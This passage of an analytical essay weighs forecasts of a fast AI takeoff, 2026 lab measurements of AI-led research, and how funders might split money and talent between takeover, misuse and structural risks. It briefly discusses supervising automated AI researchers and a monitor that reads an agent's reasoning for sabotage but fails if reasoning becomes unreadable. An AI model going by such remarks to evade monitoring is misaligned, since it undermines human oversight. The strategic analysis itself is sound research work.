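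Some of the disagreement has narrowed. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later since 2023 and Erdil's earlier. But even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gives his milestone only a 27% chance of arriving by 2028, the year he considers most likely. Ord gives his own milestone about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

### Forecasts of takeoff length

In 2025 the AI Futures Project's median forecast was that AI would take eight months to go from coding better than any human to being a superintelligent AI researcher, and five more months to become superintelligent in every field. This was faster than Davidson and Houlden's own median forecast, but they didn't consider it extreme and gave roughly a 20% chance of an even faster takeoff.

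By 2026 the AI Futures Project was also using a worked example in which 18 months separate an automated coder from AI that outperforms the top experts. In November, Gan (2026) built a model around this example in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The 18-month gap is an assumption, so Gan's results are not evidence that takeoff would be that short. The gap also has different endpoints from the 13 months in the 2025 forecast, so the longer figure doesn't show that the group now expects a slower takeoff.

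Other forecasters were more doubtful in 2025. Erdil and his co-author Matthew Barnett were sceptical that accelerating software progress could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. In August METR published a pilot survey about effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. These figures combine doubts about when automation would arrive with doubts about how fast progress would then be. A respondent who thought automation would certainly bring a fast takeoff, but not before 2035, would have answered close to zero.

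A fast takeoff is thought to be more likely if AI automates research early, mainly because r will probably fall over time. The sooner AI takes over research, the more discoveries remain to be made and the more likely it is that r is still above 1. Davidson and Houlden expect r to fall by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement in software, which takes about two years at the recent pace. At that rate, if automating research in 2030 would give an r of 1.2, automating it in about 2033 would give an r below 1.

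An early takeoff would probably also happen while laboratories were still adding chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the size of the economy may slow that growth later. But a later takeoff would begin with more chips, and so more automated researchers, which could make it faster. Earlier takeoffs therefore only tend to be faster, and a surprise about timing should change a forecast of speed only moderately, or the reverse.

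### What laboratories measured in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. Sarma and colleagues had suggested earlier that year that planners should rethink their longer timelines if AI automated more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic got about halfway there in six months, if leading the work under supervision counts as automating it.

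The effect on the pace of research was smaller. In a risk report that August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because even if the tasks that Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have moved only about 35% faster.

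Estimates of the gain to individual researchers are higher. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagree with him, and he makes a large assumption about quality. Even if he is right, a researcher who works twice as fast still has to wait for chips, training runs and colleagues' reviews, so the laboratory's overall pace may not have doubled.

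OpenAI claimed in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It used the term for a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers were certainly using AI much more. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from about $50 in April to about $600 in late August. This spending indicates how much researchers value the agents, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

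Both companies measured themselves, and much of the evidence on productivity comes from asking staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's risk report from February, cautions that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

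Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to check whether the loop had begun to sustain itself, meaning that progress would accelerate without any more people or chips. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Software has to become roughly 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. They assumed that 1% more research effort yields about 1% more efficiency, because both seem to have tripled each year. So the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, which is enough to produce the next point.

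The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two Claude models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by 2026 engineers at Anthropic were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. The loop would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

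The authors think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, so 9% is probably too high as an average. Anthropic judged that research was not yet moving twice as fast, which would imply an average of less than 5% per point. But an average can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over just the last five points, the figure for those points would have been about 15%. The authors believe the return is increasing, citing OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

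Their result also leaves open what happens after full automation, because it describes a loop in which people still do much of the research and better AI improves only part of the process. When AI does all the research, each doubling of software doubles the research workforce, and the outcome depends on whether r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the equivalent quantity, exactly the threshold.

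METR (2026), a research note from July, includes comments from two of the authors that the calibration was a loose first draft and that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also think AI progress may speed up on tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, well before it does on messier work. Such a takeoff might look fast to people inside a laboratory but slow to those working in a hospital or a ministry.

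### The probability then and now

The chance that takeoff would be fast once AI took over AI research is different from the chance that both will happen soon. The table gives a defensible range for each, based on judgement about the forecasts and measurements above.

| | On the evidence of 2025 | On the evidence of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast, if AI takes over AI research before 2031 | 20–60% | 20–60% |
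| AI takes over AI research before 2031 | 10–60% | 20–60% |
| Both | 2–36% | 4–36% |

The 60% at the top of the first row is Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the chance of three years of progress in one. Growth in computing power would raise it, and deliberate pauses would lower it. The 20% at the bottom is the lower end of Eth and Davidson's range, 30%, reduced by a third to account for human review, regulation and decisions to slow down, which they left out. Someone who thinks chips for experiments are a hard limit could reasonably choose a lower figure.

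The upper figure for arrival before 2031 reflects the views of Kokotajlo and Clark. The lower figure for 2025 fits the superforecasters in METR's survey, who gave only an 8% chance that the pace would triple by 2029, and the lower figure for 2026 is close to Ord's. The last row multiplies the low figures together and the high figures together, because people who expect early automation also tend to expect a fast takeoff.

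Most of the change in estimates since 2025 is at the sceptical end, and it concerns when full automation will arrive. When Brookings gave its advice in July 2025, it was reasonable to put the chance of full automation by the end of 2030 at 10%. That estimate is much harder to defend now that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, up from almost none a year earlier. The highest estimates have not changed, because people who expected early automation had already assumed progress of this kind.

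The evidence about speed is mixed. Each step in capability now seems to add more to research productivity than the last, which strengthens the loop. But the best available calculation puts the loop below the level needed to sustain itself, human review is holding back work that AI could otherwise speed up, and the AI Futures Project and Amodei have both proposed slowing development. In 2025 the evidence did not support treating a fast takeoff before 2031 as the most likely future, and it still does not at the end of 2026. However, a planner who dismissed the possibility would have had to defend a probability near the very bottom of the range.

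## Comparing the value of the next dollar or researcher

Where a funder should send the next million dollars depends on marginal value, the good that one more dollar or researcher would do on top of what others already contribute. A 4% to 36% chance of an early, fast takeoff isn't enough to decide this, because the largest risk isn't always the best place for the next dollar. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of childhood immunisation, which is extremely effective, but which governments and large foundations already pursue so vigorously that a new donor may do more good elsewhere.

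The framework divides marginal value into three factors. Importance is the good that solving the problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem has now. Multiplied together, they give the good done by an extra dollar:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

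The last factor shrinks as the budget grows. A $1 million grant increases a $10 million budget by 10%, but a $1 billion budget by only 0.1%. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the formula is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything without an added assumption. The usual assumption is that importance and tractability stay constant as the budget grows.

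### The logarithmic rule

If they do stay constant, total benefit grows with the logarithm of the budget. Let w be importance times tractability, and x the budget:

total benefit = w × log(x)

benefit of the next dollar = w ÷ x

Every doubling then does the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Suppose area A is twice as important as area B and equally tractable, but has $400 million to B's $100 million. The next dollar is worth 2 ÷ 400 in A and 1 ÷ 100 in B, so it does half as much good in A. A funder who controlled both budgets should move money from A to B until the next dollar would do the same amount of good in either area. That happens when the budgets are proportional to the areas' importance, at about $333 million for A and $167 million for B.

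Moving that $67 million would do only about as much good as adding $25 million, or 5%, to the combined budget and keeping the old split. So the critics could be right that the next dollar should go to misuse even if the field wasted little by spending its earlier money on takeover.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the main theoretical argument for logarithmic returns. He pictured a field as a set of separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, in which the hard problems are on average no more valuable than the easy ones. If ten problems cost $1 million each, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, researchers who start with the easiest will solve the first ten for $10 million, the next ten for $100 million and the last ten for $1 billion. Each batch does the same good as the one before but costs ten times as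 much.

People don't always tackle problems in order of difficulty, so he also considered researchers who know which problems offer the best value, and researchers who know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. Returns were roughly logarithmic in both cases, though they fell more slowly in the second. In one of his examples with 100 problems, doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduced the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule.

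Some evidence from outside the models supports the rule. Cotton-Barratt notes that new drugs have reached the American market at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, although drug development may have slowed for other reasons too. He calls the rule a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation. He expects it to fail at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower. A study he cites by Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones.

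The difference matters for AI safety, which is a young field. If benefits grow with the square root of the budget, the next dollar is worth w ÷ (2√x) and does the same good in areas A and B above. The four-to-one split that looked lopsided under the logarithmic rule would then be the best possible. An argument that takeover work has had too much money therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish as well as on the budgets.

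### How the rule supports the concentration

Early work on automated AI research had very few resources. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about rapid AI progress when the funder entered AI safety in 2015, and the field was so small that most of the money went to training people and starting research centres. Even in 2024, work on automated research could draw on only part of a Coefficient budget that was less than a fifth the size of the one for 2026.

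Work to prevent AI misuse had many more potential backers than work on the safety of automated AI research. 80,000 Hours suggests judging whether a problem is neglected by asking whether markets, governments or other people trying to do good will solve it anyway. They will at least try to prevent many kinds of misuse. Banks buy protection against fraud because fraud costs them money. Governments watch for outbreaks and stockpile vaccines, and an AI lab whose model helped someone build a weapon could expect lawsuits and lost customers. In 2024, few people outside a handful of organisations had a comparable reason to study how to supervise an AI system that trains its own successor.

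However, a small budget is weak evidence of a good opportunity. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes a hypothetical world in which all funders are well informed and share the same values. They would move money until the next dollar did equal good in every cause they supported, and the causes with no money would be those not worth supporting. In the real world, some funders are well informed, so a cause may be short of money because they looked at it and found little to do. The post recommends looking for causes that other people undervalue for reasons unrelated to how much good a grant would do.

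Takeover risk passed that test fairly well in 2024. A minister who must answer for this winter's hospital admissions has little incentive to spend on a danger that has never occurred. But some informed people had considered self-improving AI and judged it unlikely or distant. A funder should have counted their judgement as evidence about w, because a less likely danger has lower expected importance.

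### How the rule counts against it

Some government spending on biodefence and some philanthropic funding for biosecurity have little to do with AI. The right x therefore weights each dollar by how much it helps with the problem in question.

As an invented example, suppose a country spends $10 billion on biodefence, 2% of which helps against AI-assisted attacks, and another $50 million directly on the AI problem. The relevant budget is then $250 million. Using the full $10.05 billion would make the next dollar look 40 times less valuable than it is, and counting only the $50 million would make it look five times more valuable. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, then gives a lower tractability score to problems where others are making indirect progress, because they will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

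Estimates of the effort going into takeover risk should also include commercial work. A company that sells coding agents has to stop them from deleting customers' files or ignoring instructions, and some of that work also helps keep an automated researcher under control. If a comparison counts antivirus software as effort against misuse but leaves out this work, it will make takeover look more neglected than it is.

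How broadly someone defines a problem also affects the result. 80,000 Hours warns that "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Similarly, "supervising automated AI researchers" will tend to look better than "misuse", which is a broader category. It would be fairer to compare supervision with an equally narrow misuse problem, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to catch sequences that an AI model has disguised.

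Structural risks have few natural funders. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, ranks several challenges by how strongly nearly everyone would want to solve them if they saw them coming. Catastrophes such as pandemics come first, followed by concentration of power, damage to a society's ability to form accurate beliefs, and the corruption of human values. The ranking is a judgement without data behind it, but the reasoning is plausible. A company that stands to gain a monopoly won't pay to prevent it, and the people who would lose from it may each lose too little to organise. Structural risks are therefore better candidates for philanthropy than a simple count of spending would suggest. But they may not be tractable, and funders have less evidence about what $10 million would achieve against concentration of power than in a DNA screening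 programme.

The rapid growth of AI safety funding also lowers the value of the next dollar. Manifund's estimates imply that giving will roughly triple in 2026. If the value of a dollar depends on the annual budget, the next dollar is worth about a third of what it was in 2025. But solved problems stay solved, so Cotton-Barratt's reasoning applies more naturally to total spending to date. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic funding for the field up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion. On that measure, this year's giving lowers the value of the next dollar by at least roughly 30%. Either way, the growth weakens the case for AI safety as a whole more than it changes the ranking of areas within it, because funding for work on misuse is also growing quickly.

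The value of the next dollar also depends on what later donors are likely to fund. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. A commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) predicted that this money would reach mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but probably not PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. If the prediction is right, a donor who pays for interpretability today mostly brings forward work that others would soon have paid for. The same is probably true of much technical research on automated AI researchers.

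### Where returns rise

The rule w ÷ x can't be right for very small budgets, because it makes the first dollar almost infinitely valuable. In practice, a new research group's first dollar is useless until the group has enough money to pay a salary. Cotton-Barratt describes how the rule fails for a project that needs 1,000 units of predictable work in addition to a task of unknown difficulty. Nobody can finish that project with 900 units, however easy the uncertain task turns out to be.

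Work on misuse and structural risks has many thresholds of this kind. A team that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge needs biologists, engineers and secure computers before it can report anything. If only half of DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can buy from the other half. Political campaigns have a threshold too, as a commenter on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* pointed out, because a bill that falls one vote short of a majority doesn't pass.

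Shared infrastructure has a similar effect, because once someone has built good software for testing AI agents in a sealed environment, every later experiment costs less. New questions can also keep returns from falling. Before coding agents existed, researchers had to imagine how an automated AI researcher might misbehave, but now they can watch one at work. Cotton-Barratt thinks that more work in a field usually increases the number of questions under study. If that happened here, w grew along with x, and the next dollar for work on automated research may have lost much less value than the budget figures suggest.

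80,000 Hours expects rising returns to be more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. Rising returns may still last longer in philanthropy than in business. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* explains that a firm with rising returns can cut its prices, take customers from its rivals and expand until the returns stop rising. A research institute has to persuade donors, who may never find out that a larger grant would have achieved more per dollar. Funders should therefore compare amounts that are large enough to be usable. If two new groups each need $4 million to function, a funder with $4 million should pay for one of them, even if both areas have equal weights and the proportional rule would split the money.

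Some defenders treat alignment itself as a threshold, because methods of oversight either work by the time takeoff begins or they don't. But *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that when the threshold is uncertain, a further increase in effort is unlikely to decide the outcome. If the effort required lies somewhere between a and b, with every doubling in that range equally likely to contain it, then raising the world's effort from z to z′ increases the chance of success by log(z′/z) ÷ log(b/a).

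Suppose that alignment could cost anything from $1 billion to $1 trillion, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that the world will spend $10 billion on it. Another $1 billion would raise the chance of success by about 1.4 percentage points. Someone certain that the cost was $10.5 billion would instead expect the extra money to raise the chance from zero to 100%. Spending $1 billion for a 1.4-point increase may still be excellent value if human control of the future is at stake, but it should be compared with what the same money would do against pandemics.

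### Scarce people and scarce money

The next dollar and the next researcher may have different best uses. If a field has $100 million but only 40 people who can each direct $2 million of research well, $20 million goes unused. An extra dollar then achieves nothing for now, while one more such person would allow the field to use another $2 million.

AI safety in 2026 resembles this example. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and vet projects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of grantmakers at a few dozen worldwide. It also reports a need for people with both technical and policy skills, and a shortage of senior staff who know the field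 well enough to run organisations. Recruiters have a reason to stress a shortage, but in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* a funder offered $5,000 to anyone who successfully referred a recruiter, which suggests that it believed its own account.

Alignment funding can also crowd out other work by competing for scarce talent. A foundation can triple its alignment budget in a year, but the number of experienced people can't triple that fast. Some of the new money will therefore go into higher salaries, which may attract people who would otherwise have worked on pandemics or cyber defence. Misuse work could lose its best staff even while its budget grew.

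The shortage also affects which area can use more money well. Projects on misuse can recruit from large existing professions, such as virology and network security. Very few people have experience supervising AI systems that do research, and many of them work at the laboratories. So in 2026 an extra $10 million may do more good if spent on misuse, while someone who already understands how laboratories train their best models may do more good working on automated research. Nobody has measured either effect. A good manager with no technical specialism could be equally useful in both areas.

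Short timelines make the shortage of people worse. Forethought argues that if AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, it will be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars, because there won't be enough time to train the researchers or build up the organisations.

### Choosing when to act

The value of a year's work also depends on when someone does it. In a 2014 essay on when to work on reducing existential risk, Ord gave one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what would help. A person who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may discover that another danger was more important, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

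Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Correcting a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and skills and recruits are useful for longer if they come early. Ord thought such work might be worth ten times as much early on. Some research also has to happen in sequence, though he was unsure how early that work had to begin. Experts at the time expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on strategy, skills and recruitment, and doing more of the research on specific risks after that.

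That decade ended in 2024, so the field turned to specific research at about the time Ord had proposed. But his reasoning doesn't favour automated research as the subject. Nearsightedness is a smaller problem for work on misuse, because defenders can study attacks criminals already make, while the systems that would take over a laboratory's research don't exist yet.

Ord later added a note about a consideration on the other side, which he credited to Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each of them matters more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at AI that arrives within twenty years with work aimed at AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. Assuming logarithmic returns, he multiplied three ratios:

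value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = (chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI) × (relevance of today's work to early AI ÷ its relevance to late AI) × (total effort that late AI will receive ÷ total effort that early AI will receive)

He asked colleagues for estimates. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and that late AI would receive ten times as much effort. Multiplying these estimates makes direct work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as direct work on late AI.

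His other model assumed that work today attracts more work tomorrow, so effort on each problem grows exponentially until people need the solution. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median answer was that late AI had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, and makes work on late AI about 50% more valuable. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

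These results are very uncertain. Combining the lowest answers to each question in the direct-work model gives a ratio of about 0.1, and combining the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If returns follow a square root instead, the tenfold difference in effort changes the value of the next dollar or researcher by a factor of only a little over three, and the threefold advantage of early AI disappears.

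The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later modelled the same choice for funders and concluded that they should probably spend more now. It named the FTX Foundation among the funders with a crucial role. The foundation collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it, and donors who had counted on its money for later years did not get it.

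Cotton-Barratt meant his approach to apply to any pair of risks, and defenders of the focus on automated research can use it to support their case. Each serious cyberattack or attempted bioweapon will bring new money to preventing misuse, whereas a fast takeoff may leave no time for anyone to add to what the field has already done. But his main conclusion was that people should prioritize risks that might come early. A model can help an attacker make a pathogen before any model can run a laboratory's research, so on many forecasts AI-assisted bioterrorism comes first.

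## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Cotton-Barratt advised people to prioritise risks that might come early, but that advice doesn't settle how much of a budget those risks should get. A funder who sees a 20% chance that AI will take over AI research within five years could spend 20% of her money on that scenario, 40%, or nearly all of it. The right amount depends partly on leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario happens. If a year's work would do three times as much good if automation comes in 2028 as it would if automation comes in 2038, the early scenario should get more effort than its probability alone would justify.

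A planner who gives more weight to early arrival has more reason to accept the field's focus on automated research. Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026), in the podcast episode *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But if AI transformed the world within two years, he would bet that a laboratory had recklessly started a loop of self-improvement. A later arrival could come about in many other ways.

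### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

As Cotton-Barratt noted, each person matters more if the danger comes before many others have joined the work. People who prepare for early arrival also know more about what to prepare for. The leading companies in 2028 will probably be today's leaders, using similar methods to train similar models, and the same president will be in the White House. A researcher who finds a good way to supervise today's coding agents can expect it to work on the agents of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research adds that people tend to think more practically about a danger that is close.

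Early arrival is probably also more dangerous, because safety methods would be less developed and a fast takeoff would be more likely. Greenblatt thinks that most kinds of work do more good in riskier worlds, but this depends on how large the risk is. If the chance of takeover is 20% when automation comes early and 2% when it comes late, the early world has far more risk to remove. But if the chances are 99% and 60%, extra work may change almost nothing in the early world, while it could prevent a takeover in the late one. So someone extremely pessimistic about early arrival has a reason to prepare for a later one.

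The last argument for favouring early arrival is option value, the benefit of keeping later choices open. Researchers who prepare for early arrival first can turn to late arrival if the early date passes, but those who prepare for late arrival first can't go back if AI arrives early. Suppose 100 researchers start work in 2026, knowing that AI will take over AI research in either 2031 or 2041. If they divide their time equally until 2031, the early scenario gets 250 researcher-years of preparation. If the takeover doesn't happen in 2031, the late scenario gets 1,250 in total, including 1,000 from the following decade. If they all work on the early scenario first, it gets 500 researcher-years and the late one still gets 1,000.

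This argument is weaker for money. Researchers get new working hours every year, but a donor who spends all of a fixed endowment before 2031 has nothing left for 2041.

### Work that takes years

The example of the 100 researchers assumes that work on the late scenario can wait, but some of it has to start early because its steps must be done in order. Suppose a treaty limiting AI would take twelve years, because engineers would have to find ways to verify compliance before governments could negotiate the treaty and then ratify it. If work started in 2031, it would finish in 2043, two years too late, and hiring twice as many people might not shorten it by even a year.

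Ord gave Wiblin an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the number of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and each needed proof that the other was doing so. Eventually someone suggested sawing the bombers in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Ord thinks people find solutions like this only after working on a problem for a long time. This one also couldn't be used until governments were willing to destroy weapons they had already paid for.

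Careers and institutions can take just as long. A graduate who joins a ministry in 2027 may need ten years to reach an influential post. In a January 2026 Forethought research note comparing early and late arrival, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor give the example of supporting candidates for state office. Successful candidates can move up to national politics, but that won't matter if AI takes over AI research first. They also mention building up AI safety research in China, which would take many years and matter most if China led AI development by then.

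A later arrival also gives resources time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6. Growth on that scale is a reason to recruit and train people now for work in the 2030s.

People will understand the problem better by then, too. In the past few years, researchers have published the first detailed analyses of AI-enabled coups and of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. In another decade, researchers might find more such dangers and better ways to deal with them.

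Options that look politically unrealistic today may also become feasible. Ord suggests that mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters, and that national or international projects might replace private companies at the frontier. A funder who considered only what the present Congress would pass could therefore miss a policy with a good chance of passing in 2035.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

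Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, makes the fullest case for preparing for a wide range of dates. He argues that people should spread their beliefs over many years rather than adopt short or long timelines, because well-informed people disagree and no one is in a good position to judge all the kinds of evidence they rely on.

Ord breaks down Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. It implies a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

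Forecasts also change quickly. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that many experts had longer timelines early in the year than a year before, and that another large shift was under way by the time he published a video explaining why. If the field rebuilt its plans around each new consensus, it would never finish a five-year project.

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. He compares policymakers who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. It probably won't until transformative AI is almost here, and by then only the crudest responses will be possible.

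His remedy begins with hedging against early arrival. Society is least prepared for it, so he thinks the overall portfolio of work should lean towards it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, and he urges governments, academics and civil society to do more. But he believes that people already working on the transition to advanced AI are hedging strongly, and he sees a risk that they are "actively betting on it coming early". He isn't sure, because he doesn't know the full range of work under way.

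Whether favoring early arrival is a hedge or a bet depends on how much of the effort goes to it. Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. If work has three times as much leverage in worlds where it arrives that early, those worlds carry about 43% of the total weight when weighted by probability and leverage, and 43% is also the right share of effort if returns are logarithmic. To justify a share of 80%, early worlds would need 16 times the leverage of later ones. Someone who puts the chance at 50% could justify the same share with only four times the leverage. Nobody has sorted the field's spending by the arrival date it assumes, so outsiders cannot tell whether Ord's worry is correct.

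Ord also thinks planners underestimate how different the world could be by 2035. Other companies might lead AI, perhaps after the collapse of a financial bubble. American export controls might have pushed China to build a stronger chip industry of its own. The technology could also be unfamiliar, as large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. He therefore advises people to spend less time on daily AI news, be less enthusiastic about plans that depend on the details of today's world, and be slower to compromise their values to please those now in power.

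Several of his examples of slow projects come from his own life. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he feared that advanced AI might come too soon for it to matter. He now often meets people working on these risks who say that the book inspired them. These examples show that a slow project can do a great deal of good, but they don't show how often that happens, because he chose to mention successes and many organisations and books achieve very little.

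Ord's calculation for a new book is more general. He allows five years for planning, writing and publishing it and for readers to act on it. With a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord acknowledges that this leaves out the extra leverage of work that has its effect sooner, which in some cases matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

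We can include that leverage by asking how much better than a quick project a five-year project has to be. Suppose the quick project does some good whenever AI arrives, and the five-year project does none if AI arrives within five years. Let p be the chance of arrival within five years, and m the leverage of early worlds relative to later ones. Then:

how many times better the five-year project must be = 1 + (p × m) ÷ (1 − p)

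The values of m in this table are illustrative.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | m = 1 | m = 1.5 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, Ord's estimate | 1.25 times better | 1.4 times better | 1.75 times better |
| 50%, Greenblatt's estimate | 2 times better | 2.5 times better | 4 times better |

Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. At Ord's probability, a project that much better than the alternative would be worth starting even if early worlds had three times the leverage, but at Greenblatt's probability it would have to be exceptional. But they were forecasting different things. Greenblatt's 50% is for the full automation of AI research, and a book could still influence what people do in the months or years after that, so the lower row probably overstates the loss.

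In his interview with Wiblin, Ord accepted that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but said this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. He suspects that some people avoid slow projects because they would feel foolish if AI made years of their work obsolete. Feeling foolish wouldn't show that they had chosen badly given the evidence they had.

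Ord wants governments and the safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible period, while each person works on whichever period suits them rather than hedging. A security engineer at a leading laboratory can concentrate on the next two years, and a student who could become a senior diplomat can plan for 2040.

### Whether work for early arrival stays useful

Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but still concluded that most people, or at least most of the skilled labour in the field, should focus on early arrival. One of his reasons is that he expects this work to remain useful if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at late arrival seems to help less if AI comes early.

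Security work fits his claim well. A company in 2035 will still need to stop thieves from copying its models, however those models work. Engineers who learn to do this in 2027 can teach others, and they can move to another company if today's leaders fall behind. A law that makes developers report serious accidents could also outlast several governments.

Technical work on supervising AI keeps only part of its value if automated AI research arrives late. Suppose a team builds a monitor that reads an AI agent's written reasoning for signs of sabotage. The monitor might catch a dangerous system in 2028, but it would be useless in 2035 if models no longer reasoned in words that people could read. The team would still have trained researchers and learned how to test a monitor. MacAskill and Taylor similarly say that direct work on early scenarios builds a research community that can later turn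 to other problems.

Political alliances may not last even that long. An adviser who wins the trust of the current administration could lose most of her influence in January 2029. If she gained that trust by endorsing policies that the next administration despises, the alliance could do her cause more harm than good.

Public warnings carry a similar danger. If a campaign tells voters to expect automated AI research by 2028 and it doesn't arrive, they may ignore the campaign in 2029. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although its authors meant it as an illustration.

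The belief that AI will arrive soon can also lead people to speed it up. A company may decide that somebody will build dangerous AI within a few years anyway, so it should reach the frontier first to make the technology safe. If AI would otherwise have come much later, the company has used up time that everyone needed. Greenblatt accepts that people who focus on early arrival should think about harm in scenarios where AI arrives later, but he considers such harm a minor problem in most cases. That seems right for a researcher who studies monitoring, but much less so for a company that trains frontier models.

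Work aimed at late arrival may also be more useful in early scenarios than Greenblatt expects. Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people should continue some research even if they cannot finish it in time, because AI systems could finish it. One of his examples is agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and make decisions. With a half-developed theory, people could give an AI clearer instructions than with no theory, and they would depend less on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

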